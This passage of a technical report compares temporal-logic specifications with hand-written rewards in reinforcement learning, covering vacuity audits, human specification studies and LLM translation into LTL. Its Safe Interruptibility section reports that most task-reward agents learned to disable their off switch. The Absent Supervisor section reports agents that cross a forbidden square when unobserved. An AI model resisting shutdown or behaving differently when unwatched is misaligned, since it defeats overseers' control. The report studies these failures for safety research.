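Experiments with a cart balancing a pole gave similar results. The cart earned reward only within 2.4 units of the centre, and the incorrect formula required it to stay within 2. Without advice, the cart usually failed to learn to stay in range. Shaping and the shield both helped, but the shield restricted the cart too much and earned less reward than shaping.

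These errors were mild, because the kitchen did contain rubbish and a cart that stays within 2 units also stays within 2.4. Jiang and colleagues leave the study of advice designed to hinder learning to future work. Their theorem would still apply to such advice, but it concerns which policy is best and doesn't limit how long the agent might take to find that policy.

An appendix directly compares formula-based shaping with hand-designed shaping. An agent in a 6 × 6 grid had to repeatedly reach a square worth 100 points. The hand-designed potential, taken from earlier experiments by Ng and colleagues, was minus the distance to the square. The formula-based potential favoured moving down or right. The two performed similarly, both in the open grid and after the researchers added a wall that made "down or right" wrong in places. The comparison used the average original reward, so neither potential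 had a built-in advantage.

This arrangement protects the agent from mistakes in the formula but, like other potential-based shaping, leaves mistakes in the original reward untouched.

### Faster learning or better agreement

A reward derived from a temporal-logic specification can outperform a hand-designed one because it matches the evaluation objective more closely or because the algorithm learns faster from it. The success rate after a fixed amount of training does not separate these two effects.

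In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the benefit is in learning, because all the agents had the same objective and the shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's results show that learning can even improve when the algorithm departs from the objective in their theorems. Those theorems apply when the shaping uses the same discount as the learning algorithm, which was 0.995. With that setting, the satisfaction rate in the plane fell to 0%. The rate was 64% when they left the shaping undiscounted, as in HPRS, but the algorithm was then no longer maximising exactly the return in the theorems.

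The sign of the potential may be responsible. Robustness is negative until the agent satisfies the specification. With a potential of −5 and their reward scale of 5, an agent that stands still gets

5 × [0.995 × (−5) − (−5)] = 0.125

at every step. A penalty at the end of the run balances these payments in the total, but an agent that has only begun to learn may not connect the two.

Researchers could tell whether the reward or the training is at fault by scoring each policy on the other's reward too. The +1/+10 coffee reward is itself flawed, because the hoarding robot earns more of it than the delivering robot. If the delivering robot had earned more, training would have failed to find the higher-scoring policy.

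The same check would help explain HPRS's largest win, on the walker task with holes and obstacles, where the walker trained with HPRS finished safely in 85% of runs and the one trained with the expert reward in 29%. If the HPRS walker also earns more of the expert reward than the other walker does, then the expert reward already favoured the better behaviour and training failed to find it. The results on flat ground suggest this, since the walker trained there with the expert reward finished safely in 99% of runs. Berducci and colleagues also attribute HPRS's advantage to a more effective learning signal within the available training budget. If they are right, the 56-percentage-point gap comes mostly from faster learning and is weak evidence about which reward agrees better with the test.

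## Audits of policies that satisfy their formula

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a September 2026 preprint by Lorenzo Bacchiani, uses environments small enough to solve exactly, which lets researchers tell a faulty reward from unfinished training. It also examines policies that satisfy their formula every time and checks whether each part of the formula affected that result.

The agents learn by Q-learning, with a table that holds an estimated return for every action in every situation. Runs have a fixed number of steps, formulas are in LTLf, and there is no discounting. Bacchiani compares three rewards:

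- The task reward is the environment's own and ignores the formula.
- The sparse reward arrives at the end of a run, and only if the run satisfied the formula.
- The shaped reward adds potential-based extras to the sparse one as the agent gets closer to satisfying the formula.

The shaping differs slightly from the form that Ng and colleagues recommend, because the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. It is higher after a successful run than after a failed one, so success earns a little more than it would otherwise. A policy's expected return is then c + k × (satisfaction probability), with constants c and k > 0. The same policies are therefore best for the sparse reward, the shaped reward and the formula. Any difference between agents trained on the two rewards must come from the learning process.

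All the agents, including those trained on the task reward, have the automaton's memory. Bacchiani trained most of them with 50 random seeds per reward, raising the number of episodes until the learned values matched the exact optimum or the budget ran out.

This precision is possible only because the environments are tiny. Some of them came without a formula, so Bacchiani wrote one. In those environments, any conflict between the formula and the task reward partly reflects Bacchiani's choice of formula.

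### A rule that never applies

In Bacchiani's version of FrozenLake, the small grid with holes in the ice, one square has the label "act" and another the label "reset". The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The last clause means that if the agent ever steps on "act", it must later step on "reset". Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act" and so satisfies the clause vacuously. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, but only the first shows that the agent resets after acting.

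To detect this, the software makes the clause as demanding as possible by replacing "reset" with "false". The agent can then satisfy the clause only by never acting, so the formula becomes

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The route that avoids "act" satisfies this stronger formula too, so "reset" played no part in its success.

Vacuity detection comes from the model checking of hardware and software designs. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe it as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave the first formal treatment in 1997. They had found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment,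 according to Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), extended the check to every part of a formula and showed how to generate "interesting witnesses", runs that satisfy a formula non-vacuously.

Later work found harmless cases of vacuity. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a traffic light with the rule "whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green". If the light turns green at regular intervals, the words about the car make no difference, but nothing is wrong with the light. Too many false alarms from vacuity checks lead designers to ignore the real ones.

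Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank alarms by how likely the strengthened formula is to hold on a random sequence, in which every proposition is true half the time. "The light keeps turning green" holds with probability 1, so it is the least alarming, while "no car ever approaches" holds with probability 0 and is the most alarming. The FrozenLake result, "the agent never acts", belongs with the most alarming cases. For a trained agent, though, avoiding the trigger may be what the designers want, since, for example, a robot that never spills is better than one that spills and cleans up.

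### How often training leaves the rule untested

A hardware design either passes vacuously or doesn't. A trained policy may do so in some runs and not in others, so Bacchiani measures a proportion, the conditional vacuity score:

V = 1 − P(the part mattered | the run satisfied the formula)

If a policy passes through "act" and "reset" in 30 of every 100 successful runs and avoids "act" in the other 70, V for "reset" is 0.7. The score is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

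In some environments, an agent cannot satisfy the formula with a low V. The environmental floor is the lowest V a policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. On FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the route through both squares always succeeds. An agent with V = 1 therefore avoided "act" even though an equally good route went through it.

To compare rewards, Bacchiani takes each policy's V and subtracts the average V of the other trained policies that perform about equally well. Two policies count as performing equally well if their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 0.02 and their task returns differ by at most 5% of the range of task returns. The result is called matched-reference excess, and a positive value means that the policy leaves the rule untested more often than its peers do on average.

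| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Agents that avoided "act" (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The counts in the last column make the averages easier to interpret. The paper gives only one of them directly, since it reports that 44 of the 50 sparse-reward agents had a positive excess. But nothing in this version of FrozenLake is random, so a fixed policy has a V of either 0 or 1, and these counts reproduce all three averages to three decimal places. (One agent trained on the task reward never satisfied the formula, which leaves 49.)

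Of the agents trained on the sparse reward, 88% never tested the reset rule, compared with 48% of those trained on the shaped reward. The two rewards have the same best policies, and neither favours one route over the other. But an exploring agent that steps on "act" also has to find "reset" before the run ends, so early successes may come more often from runs that avoid "act", and the sparse reward may then reinforce avoiding it.

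To rule out the chosen settings as the cause, Bacchiani also ran the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a different learning algorithm, and other learning rates and exploration schedules. The experiment still covers only one formula on one map, and no other environment in the study showed this effect.

Bacchiani recommends choosing or retraining for the policy that triggers the rule, and adding tests that force the trigger. The tests seem safer, because if "act" stood for a spill, the first recommendation would favour robots that spill things. A tester can instead start the agent on the "act" square and check whether it goes on to "reset".

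### Rules that the map settles

In Taxi, another standard grid environment, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a rule that a maintenance warning must eventually lead to a visit to the maintenance location. Every agent, whichever reward it trained on, avoided the situation that triggers the warning. They all therefore satisfied the formula without showing that they would go for maintenance.

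OfficeWorld is close to this report's running example, with coffee and mail to deliver and decorations to avoid. Its map has a route that avoids the decorations without any disadvantage to the agent, and agents took such routes under all three rewards. Agents trained without the formula also had a perfect record on "never break a decoration", so that record is not evidence that the formula influenced training.

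The result was the opposite for the water tank, where a controller opens and closes an inflow so that the tank never runs dry or overflows. After each switch, the inflow must stay open or closed for a while. Keeping the water level within bounds requires switching, so the rules about switching applied in every run of the two successful agents, and V was 0 for both.

Model-checking researchers have disagreed about which of these cases matter. According to Ben-David and Kupferman, Chechik and colleagues proposed counting only vacuity caused by the environment alone, such as when nobody ever sends the request that a system is supposed to answer. Ben-David and Kupferman object that this would miss real cases. The FrozenLake results support their objection, because the agents avoided "act" even though the map didn't force them to.

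An unused part of a formula can also be harmless. In a second OfficeWorld task, the agent may collect the coffee or the mail first, and the formula joins the two orders with "or", so an agent doesn't need to use both. All the agents succeeded, each order went unused in about half of the policies, and the type of reward made no clear difference.

### Conflicts between the task reward and the formula

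Three of Bacchiani's environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each has a visible reward, which the agent maximises, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. The two differ on purpose in some of the environments. Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents on them and found that both learned to maximise the visible reward well but scored badly on the hidden performance function.

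In the environment called Safe Interruptibility, the agent has to pass through a square where, half the time, it gets switched off and stays put until the run ends. Reaching the goal earns 50, and each step costs 1, for up to 100 steps. The agent can take a longer route over a button that disables the off switch. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the one over the button takes 14. The expected returns are then

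direct route = 0.5 × (50 − 10) + 0.5 × (−100) = −30

route over the button = 50 − 14 = 36

Training on the task reward favours pressing a button that disables the off switch, and 47 of Bacchiani's 50 task-reward agents did so. The formula, F goal ∧ G ¬button, requires an agent to reach the goal and never press the button. None of the 50 sparse-reward agents or 50 shaped-reward agents pressed it. They satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the maximum possible because the off switch stops half of the runs. An evaluation based only on how often agents reached the goal would have ranked those that disabled the switch higher.

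The result is weak evidence of how often hand-designed rewards fail, because Leike and colleagues deliberately left the rule about the button out of the reward. In the example above, a penalty of more than 66 for pressing the button would make the hand-written reward favour the direct route too. The improvement came from stating the rule, which designers can do in either notation, although the formula doesn't require them to work out how large the penalty must be. The three task-reward agents that didn't press the button probably avoided it only because they had failed to learn the best policy for their reward.

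The formula also leaves out part of the intended behaviour. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but "eventually reach the goal" counts an interrupted run as a failure. An agent that maximises the satisfaction probability therefore has a reason to avoid the off switch by any means except pressing the button. If the map had a side passage around the interruption square, taking it would raise that probability. The hidden performance function reduces this problem by scoring only uninterrupted runs.

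Absent Supervisor has a similar gap. A shortcut to the goal crosses a square with a penalty of 30 that applies only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the runs. Without the supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 and the safe route earns 41, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The agents trained on the task reward satisfied Bacchiani's formula in half of their runs, as they would if they took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

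That formula was F goal ∧ G (supervisor absent → ¬punishment), where "punishment" marks the forbidden square. It forbids the square only when the supervisor is absent, so an agent could cross it while the supervisor is present and still satisfy the formula. The environment's designers want the same behaviour in both cases. The simpler rule "never enter the square" would forbid it in both.

### Learning shortfall under a faithful reward

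Two larger grids come from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which uses shields like the one in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. In both, a robot must visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The 9 × 9 grid also has bombs, and the robot may not stay on a bomb more than two steps in a row. The 15 × 9 grid also has a moving opponent. The table shows how many agents learned to satisfy Bacchiani's formulas every time on these grids and on two of the safety gridworlds.

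| Environment | Task reward | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9 grid with opponent | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky and Gold | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

On the two shielding grids, training with the sparse reward failed even after 2 million episodes, while training with the shaped reward needed at most 3,000. The sparse reward matches the formula, and the agents trained with the shaped reward satisfied that formula, so a satisfying policy exists. The failure is therefore entirely in learning, because the robot gets no reward until it has visited every region in order without an error.

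The zeros are imprecise estimates because there were so few agents. A method with a 10% success rate would still fail 28 times in a row about 5% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the shaping's advantage came from the formula. The formula for the 9 × 9 grid has a single proposition for having visited all the colours, which stays false until the robot reaches the last one, so an automaton built from it can't track progress from one colour to the next. The potential in Bacchiani's proof also depends on the environment's state, so it probably included information about the map, such as the distance still to cover. Designers could add the same information to a hand-written reward, but Bacchiani didn't train any agents on the task reward with shaping, so the comparison on these grids is mainly between rewards with and without guidance.

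The failure of the task reward may partly reflect the learning algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports that in the original experiments on the 9 × 9 grid, a Q-learning agent without a shield reached the maximum reward if the penalties for unsafe actions weren't too large. Bacchiani's agents keep separate estimates for every time step, so what they learn about a square at step 10 doesn't help them at step 11. This allows an exact comparison with the optimum, but it could slow learning considerably.

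In Whisky and Gold, the agents trained on the hand-written task reward were the ones that did poorly. Drinking the whisky earns a small bonus but makes every later action unreliable, so the best policy for the task reward avoids it, as the formula requires. Only 27 of the 50 task-reward agents learned to avoid it within the normal training budget, but longer training fixed the problem. Without the longer runs, the 54% satisfaction rate would have looked like evidence of a bad reward.

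### Removing a clause and retraining

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, retraining, and comparing the policies can mislead as a test of whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weaker one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy then also satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1. No policy can do better, so it is optimal for both formulas, under both the sparse and the shaped reward.

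On FrozenLake, removing the reset clause leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. The route that avoids "act" and the route through "act" and "reset" are both among the best policies before and after the change. An agent that switches routes after retraining may therefore only have broken a tie differently. If it keeps the same route, the clause might still have affected what it would do after stepping on "act".

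The theorem doesn't apply when no policy can satisfy the strong formula with certainty, as in Safe Interruptibility. Without the rule about the button, the formula there is just F goal. Pressing the button then raises the probability of satisfying it from 0.5 to 1, so the best policy changes and retraining should show the rule's effect.

Bacchiani also built an automatic screen that flags a change, before anyone retrains, if the weakened formula becomes trivially true or false, if it is equivalent to the original in the given environment, or if weakening another part produces the same formula. The screen covered 173 published specifications, of which 149 are formulas from DeepLTL, a method for training one agent on many LTL tasks, and 24 are tasks for reward machines. They contain 4,526 parts that a researcher could weaken. The screen flagged 3,482 of these because another part gave the same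 result and 1,297 because the whole formula depends on them. Some parts received both flags, and 631, or 14%, passed. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications.

Those numbers probably overstate the difficulty. In G ¬button, replacing "button" with "false" and replacing "¬button" with "true" both remove the rule, so the changes are duplicates. As the paper describes it, the screen would flag both, even though retraining without the rule is an informative experiment. Such duplicates are bound to be common because formulas have nested parts. A researcher can't credit one symbol rather than another in these cases, but can still test the rule as a whole.

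To check that training influence is measurable, Bacchiani trained agents on two mutually exclusive FrozenLake objectives. One required a visit to the "act" square and the other forbade it, with the same task return for both. All 50 agents in each group learned their own objective. The squares the two groups visited differed by 0.618 on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, above the 0.026 threshold for differences due to random seeds. This confirms that the measure works, but it is an easy case, because an agent that ignored its objective would have earned nothing. Starting agents on the "act" square would be a harder test of the reset rule. Agents trained with the rule would have to reach "reset" to succeed, while those trained without it could go straight to the goal.

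## Studies of people and language models writing specifications

Bacchiani's audits start from a finished formula, which somebody has to write. The case for temporal logic therefore depends partly on whether people express their intent more accurately in formulas than in rewards, and researchers have rarely observed people writing either.

### Experts writing rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had found their most recent reward by trial and error. The driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues asked had done the same. Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. Most were PhD students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course on it.

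The task is a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The evaluation objective is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent isn't hungry.

Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the evaluation objective exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one participant added shaping anyway.

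The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared that policy's score with the highest possible score. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward that encoded the wrong task in at least some layouts.

One of these rewards gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step. Suppose instead that it walks to the food, eats for 10 steps (the average time before thirst returns), and walks back thirsty:

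food 3 steps away: 3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 ≈ 11.4 in 16 steps, or 0.71 per step

food 9 steps away: 9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 ≈ 14.1 in 28 steps, or 0.50 per step

On some trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back. With those trips included, the averages fall to about 0.67 and 0.41. Under the best policy, the agent therefore eats when the food is close, but stays at the water and never eats when the food is far away. This is the same problem as the coffee loop, in a reward written by someone with training in the field.

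Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how participants chose their numbers. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states by how good each seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. For the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, the researchers reran each person's rewards with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of the three. In one case, the discarded reward led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode and the final one to 0.2. The 68% may overstate the problem, because a difference of 4 steps per episode was enough to count, and a final reward could count as overfitted even if it was the best one for the algorithm its designer had chosen.

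A larger computer experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the general finding. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

None of the participants wrote a formula, and the task doesn't suit LTL because LTL can't count steps. An agent that eats once every thousand steps would satisfy "The agent is infinitely often not hungry".

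### People writing and reading formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They first had 90 students on a logic course write questions for one another to find out which ones caused trouble, then put the most revealing questions to three more groups. Participants translated English sentences into LTL and formulas into English, and judged whether given runs satisfied given formulas.

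| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. The rates are hard to generalise because the researchers had picked questions that exposed errors, and participants had no tool for checking what their formulas meant. Some of the English was ambiguous, and 18 of the answers from the 57 students were correct for a different reasonable reading. On the other hand, each question was a single short sentence about a panel of coloured lights or a toy locomotive, much simpler than a real specification.

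The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". It appeared in at least one answer to every question and in seven of the researchers' answers. The most common mistake in reading was to think that a U b ("a until b") can hold even if b never happens. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 people in the last group made this mistake.

A missing "always" would be serious for the coffee robot. Suppose a designer writes

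F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ ¬decoration

instead of F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. Without the G, the last part applies only to the first step of the run, so the robot merely has to start somewhere other than on a decoration. Suppose also that the direct route to the office takes 6 steps and crosses a decoration, while a clear detour takes 16. Software derives a reward of 1 on delivery from the faulty formula, and the discount factor is 0.99.

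| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Training return | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction probability, formula as written | 1 | 1 |
| Satisfaction probability, formula as intended | 0 | 1 |

Training favours the direct route, and the robot gets a perfect score when tested on the same formula, although it breaks a decoration on the way. Comparing training with evaluation doesn't reveal this specification mismatch, because there is no translation mismatch or learning shortfall.

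People with more experience made another mistake. When asked to express that a light is on in exactly one state, some wrote a formula that, for "the robot takes exactly one coffee", would be F(coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee). This formula only requires that the robot eventually take a last coffee, so a robot that takes fifty cups and then stops satisfies it. One correct version is ¬coffee U (coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee), which also rules out any earlier cup. Two formal-methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

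Both faulty formulas are too permissive. *Right or Wrong* (2024) reports a similar tendency among novices writing software models. They got 37% of their properties right in relational logic, which has no temporal operators, and did worse in LTL, where their properties were often too permissive. An overly strict formula will probably produce a low success rate, but an overly permissive one makes the task easier, so the success rate won't reveal the error.

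Better notation may help. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people with a technical background answered questions about a block-sorting task. In one comparison, they got 65% right with an ordinary LTLf formula and 86% with a version split into levels. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for technical users in general.

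### Checking somebody else's formula

A second person might catch a mistake that the writer missed. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, could do this. The setting was a grid version of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it but still loses.

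Participants got 13.6 out of 30 right on average, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and checking matters most in these cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. They also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found signs of the same bias.

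Participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

That result suggests that the main difficulty is imagining every plan the rules allow, rather than reading the symbols. The experiment didn't include rewards, but a reward would probably be no easier to check, because the checker would have to work out which plan earns the most. The participants were new to the game, and engineers who check specifications for a living might do better.

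Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

### Goals compared with rewards

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared goals and rewards directly and knew of no earlier study that had done so. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked, and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and the reward was a table of scores for taking an action while a fact was true. One of the actions was to end the task.

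| Version | People | Specifications per method | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task, scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In the main study, the usual mistake in writing goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. After the researchers added animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, the two methods performed almost equally, with 11 correct goals and 10 correct rewards.

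The scoring also slightly favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct even if it allowed behaviour other than that shown in the video, but a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without the four rewards of this kind, the main study's figure for rewards falls to 37.8%, still about twice the figure for goals.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, reading a goal or a reward and picking the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards. People still preferred goals. Writing a reward took about 1.8 times as long, participants rated it as more work (12.7 against 9.4 on a 20-point scale), and 87% found goals easier to specify. Ease of use, which advocates of formulas often mention, was therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

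The goals in this study describe final states, not temporal formulas, so the results don't apply directly to LTL. The most common mistake might even disappear in LTL, because F(holding ∧ F delivered) is a sensible way to require that the robot picks up the suitcase and later delivers it. But people writing in LTL could make other mistakes, such as leaving out "always". The tasks were also deterministic and gave the agent no opportunity to get stuck in a loop, which rules out the main problem that Booth and colleagues' experts had. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

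The evidence so far doesn't establish that people state their intent more accurately in temporal logic than in rewards. The 53% of experts who wrote a faulty reward and the 28% of researchers' answers that contained a faulty formula are not directly comparable, because the experts had to design an objective for a task with several layouts, while the researchers translated one sentence at a time.

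### Language models as translators

Designers may not have to write the formula themselves. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists alternatives, including structured English, graphical tools and software that learns formulas from demonstrations. Translating ordinary language into formulas has become popular since large language models arrived.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into stages. For the instruction "bring coffee to the office and never touch a decoration", lifting picks out the phrases that stand for propositions, such as "touch a decoration". Translation produces the logical structure, including the operators F and G. Grounding connects each proposition to a condition that the software can check in the robot's world. A system can get the structure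 right and still connect "office" to the wrong room.

Scoring a translation by comparing its text with a reference answer is simple but too strict, since ¬F decoration and G ¬decoration mean the same thing. Software can instead check whether the two formulas accept exactly the same runs. English and colleagues also supply one run that satisfies each reference formula and one that violates it, so a system can test its own output. But two runs can't rule out every mistake. For example, if the violating run starts on a decoration, the coffee formula with the missing "always" passes both tests.

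*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) studies translation into logics about what groups of agents can achieve. When a translation doesn't exactly match the reference, another language model judges it. The judge can accept a faithful translation that uses different names for the same agents or propositions, but it can also make mistakes.

Earlier studies often reported accuracies above 90%. English and colleagues found that existing systems reliably did well at lifting and translation but struggled with grounding, which most of the earlier studies had not tested. Later benchmarks show that translation isn't solved either.

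Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, randomly generated 897 different LTL formulas, some with up to nine nested temporal operators. They turned the formulas into English with fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the sentences. Five models then translated the paraphrases back into LTL, and a translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right, GPT-5.5 got 67%, and the other three got between 47% and 59%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex.

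Some of the faults were in the paraphrases the models were asked to translate. The researchers inspected each paraphrase that no model translated correctly, and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by about 10 percentage points. Because every model had already failed the paraphrases they inspected, the corrections could only raise the scores. Randomly generated formulas are also stranger than most instructions to a robot, so real tasks may be easier.

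Simple formulas caused errors too. In Bayat and colleagues' test, the best score on the 42 distinct formulas behind English and colleagues' benchmark was 76%, although earlier results on that benchmark were around 95% to 100%. Differences in prompts or training may explain part of the gap. Unstated requirements in the benchmark's sentences may also contribute. For example, one sentence has the form "if this holds and that holds next, then a third thing holds in the step after that", but its reference formula begins with "always", which the sentence doesn't contain. A model has to guess the "always" to match the reference formula. The most common human mistake was to leave out an "always" that the writer needed, so the right reading of such a sentence depends on what the writer meant.

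Repeated attempts don't always help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models and collected five translations of each requirement from each model. For each of nine requirements, at least 83% of the translations were correct. For the two hardest, only 17% and 27% were correct. Four of the six models failed all five attempts at the hardest requirement, which suggests a consistent misreading rather than chance.

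Automatic checks catch malformed formulas much better than wrong ones. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the system's outputs had correct syntax, could be satisfied by some run and weren't trivially true, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning. So at least 58% passed every check but were wrong. In *LTLGuard* (2026), grammar constraints and retrieved examples raised the share of well-formed formulas written by a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 93%, but the share with the correct meaning never exceeded 40%.

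### Asking the user to confirm

A translation can be well formed but wrong, so some systems ask a person for help. English and colleagues describe one that estimates its own uncertainty and passes the sentence to a human when its confidence is too low. This doesn't catch sentences that the model mistranslates with high confidence.

Bayat and colleagues have the user check every formula. Their software translates the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user must approve the resulting sentence before the software builds a controller. The fixed rules matter because a language model might write a description closer to the original request than to the formula. For the faulty coffee formula, the sentence would require that the robot eventually gets coffee and then reaches the office, and that it is not on a decoration. An attentive user might ask when the last part applies. But in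 Siu and colleagues' experiment, people who read English versions of the specifications judged them no more accurately than people who read formulas, and they tended to approve. Bayat and colleagues measure how often the models translate correctly, but they don't measure how often users notice incorrect translations.

Such a system relies heavily on the user's approval. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) discusses a planner that follows spoken or written instructions, and notes that any claim of correctness is relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the actions in the model. Inspection is needed to judge whether these match what the user meant.

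### Repairing a formula when learning stalls

Other software changes the formula during training. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which splits a specification written in the language SPECTRL into small tasks. Each task requires the agent to get from one region to another without leaving a safe area. If the agent's success rate on a task stays below a threshold, AutoSpec tries to change the specification based on where the agent's runs succeeded and failed.

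| Change | Difficulty in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target to the part that runs have reached | The goal region includes a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
| Forbid the area where runs failed | The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint in the middle | The route is long | 20% | 90% |
| Keep only the starting points that led to success | The goal is out of reach from some starting points | 40% | 80% |

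If none of these changes works, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region in the specification. On maps of 100 rooms with randomly placed walls, the changes together raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%. AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When the researchers combined it with a learning algorithm that spread its exploration too thinly, the agent never completed several of the small tasks, so AutoSpec could not help.

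Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original, so the software can't make a task easier by dropping a rule. For example, if the original specification forbids breaking decorations, so does the repaired one. Adjusting a reward by trial and error doesn't guarantee that the original requirements still hold.

However, the proof applies to the formula as written, which may be looser than what the designers intended. Suppose the label "office" covers a whole room, but the designers want the coffee on a desk at the far end. Early in training, the robot's few successful runs all stop just inside the door. AutoSpec could then shrink "office" to the area by the door, because runs have succeeded there. Every later success would satisfy both versions of the formula, but a delivery to the desk would no longer count under the new one.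 AutoSpec would have narrowed the behaviours that the formula allows to those that are easy for the agent.

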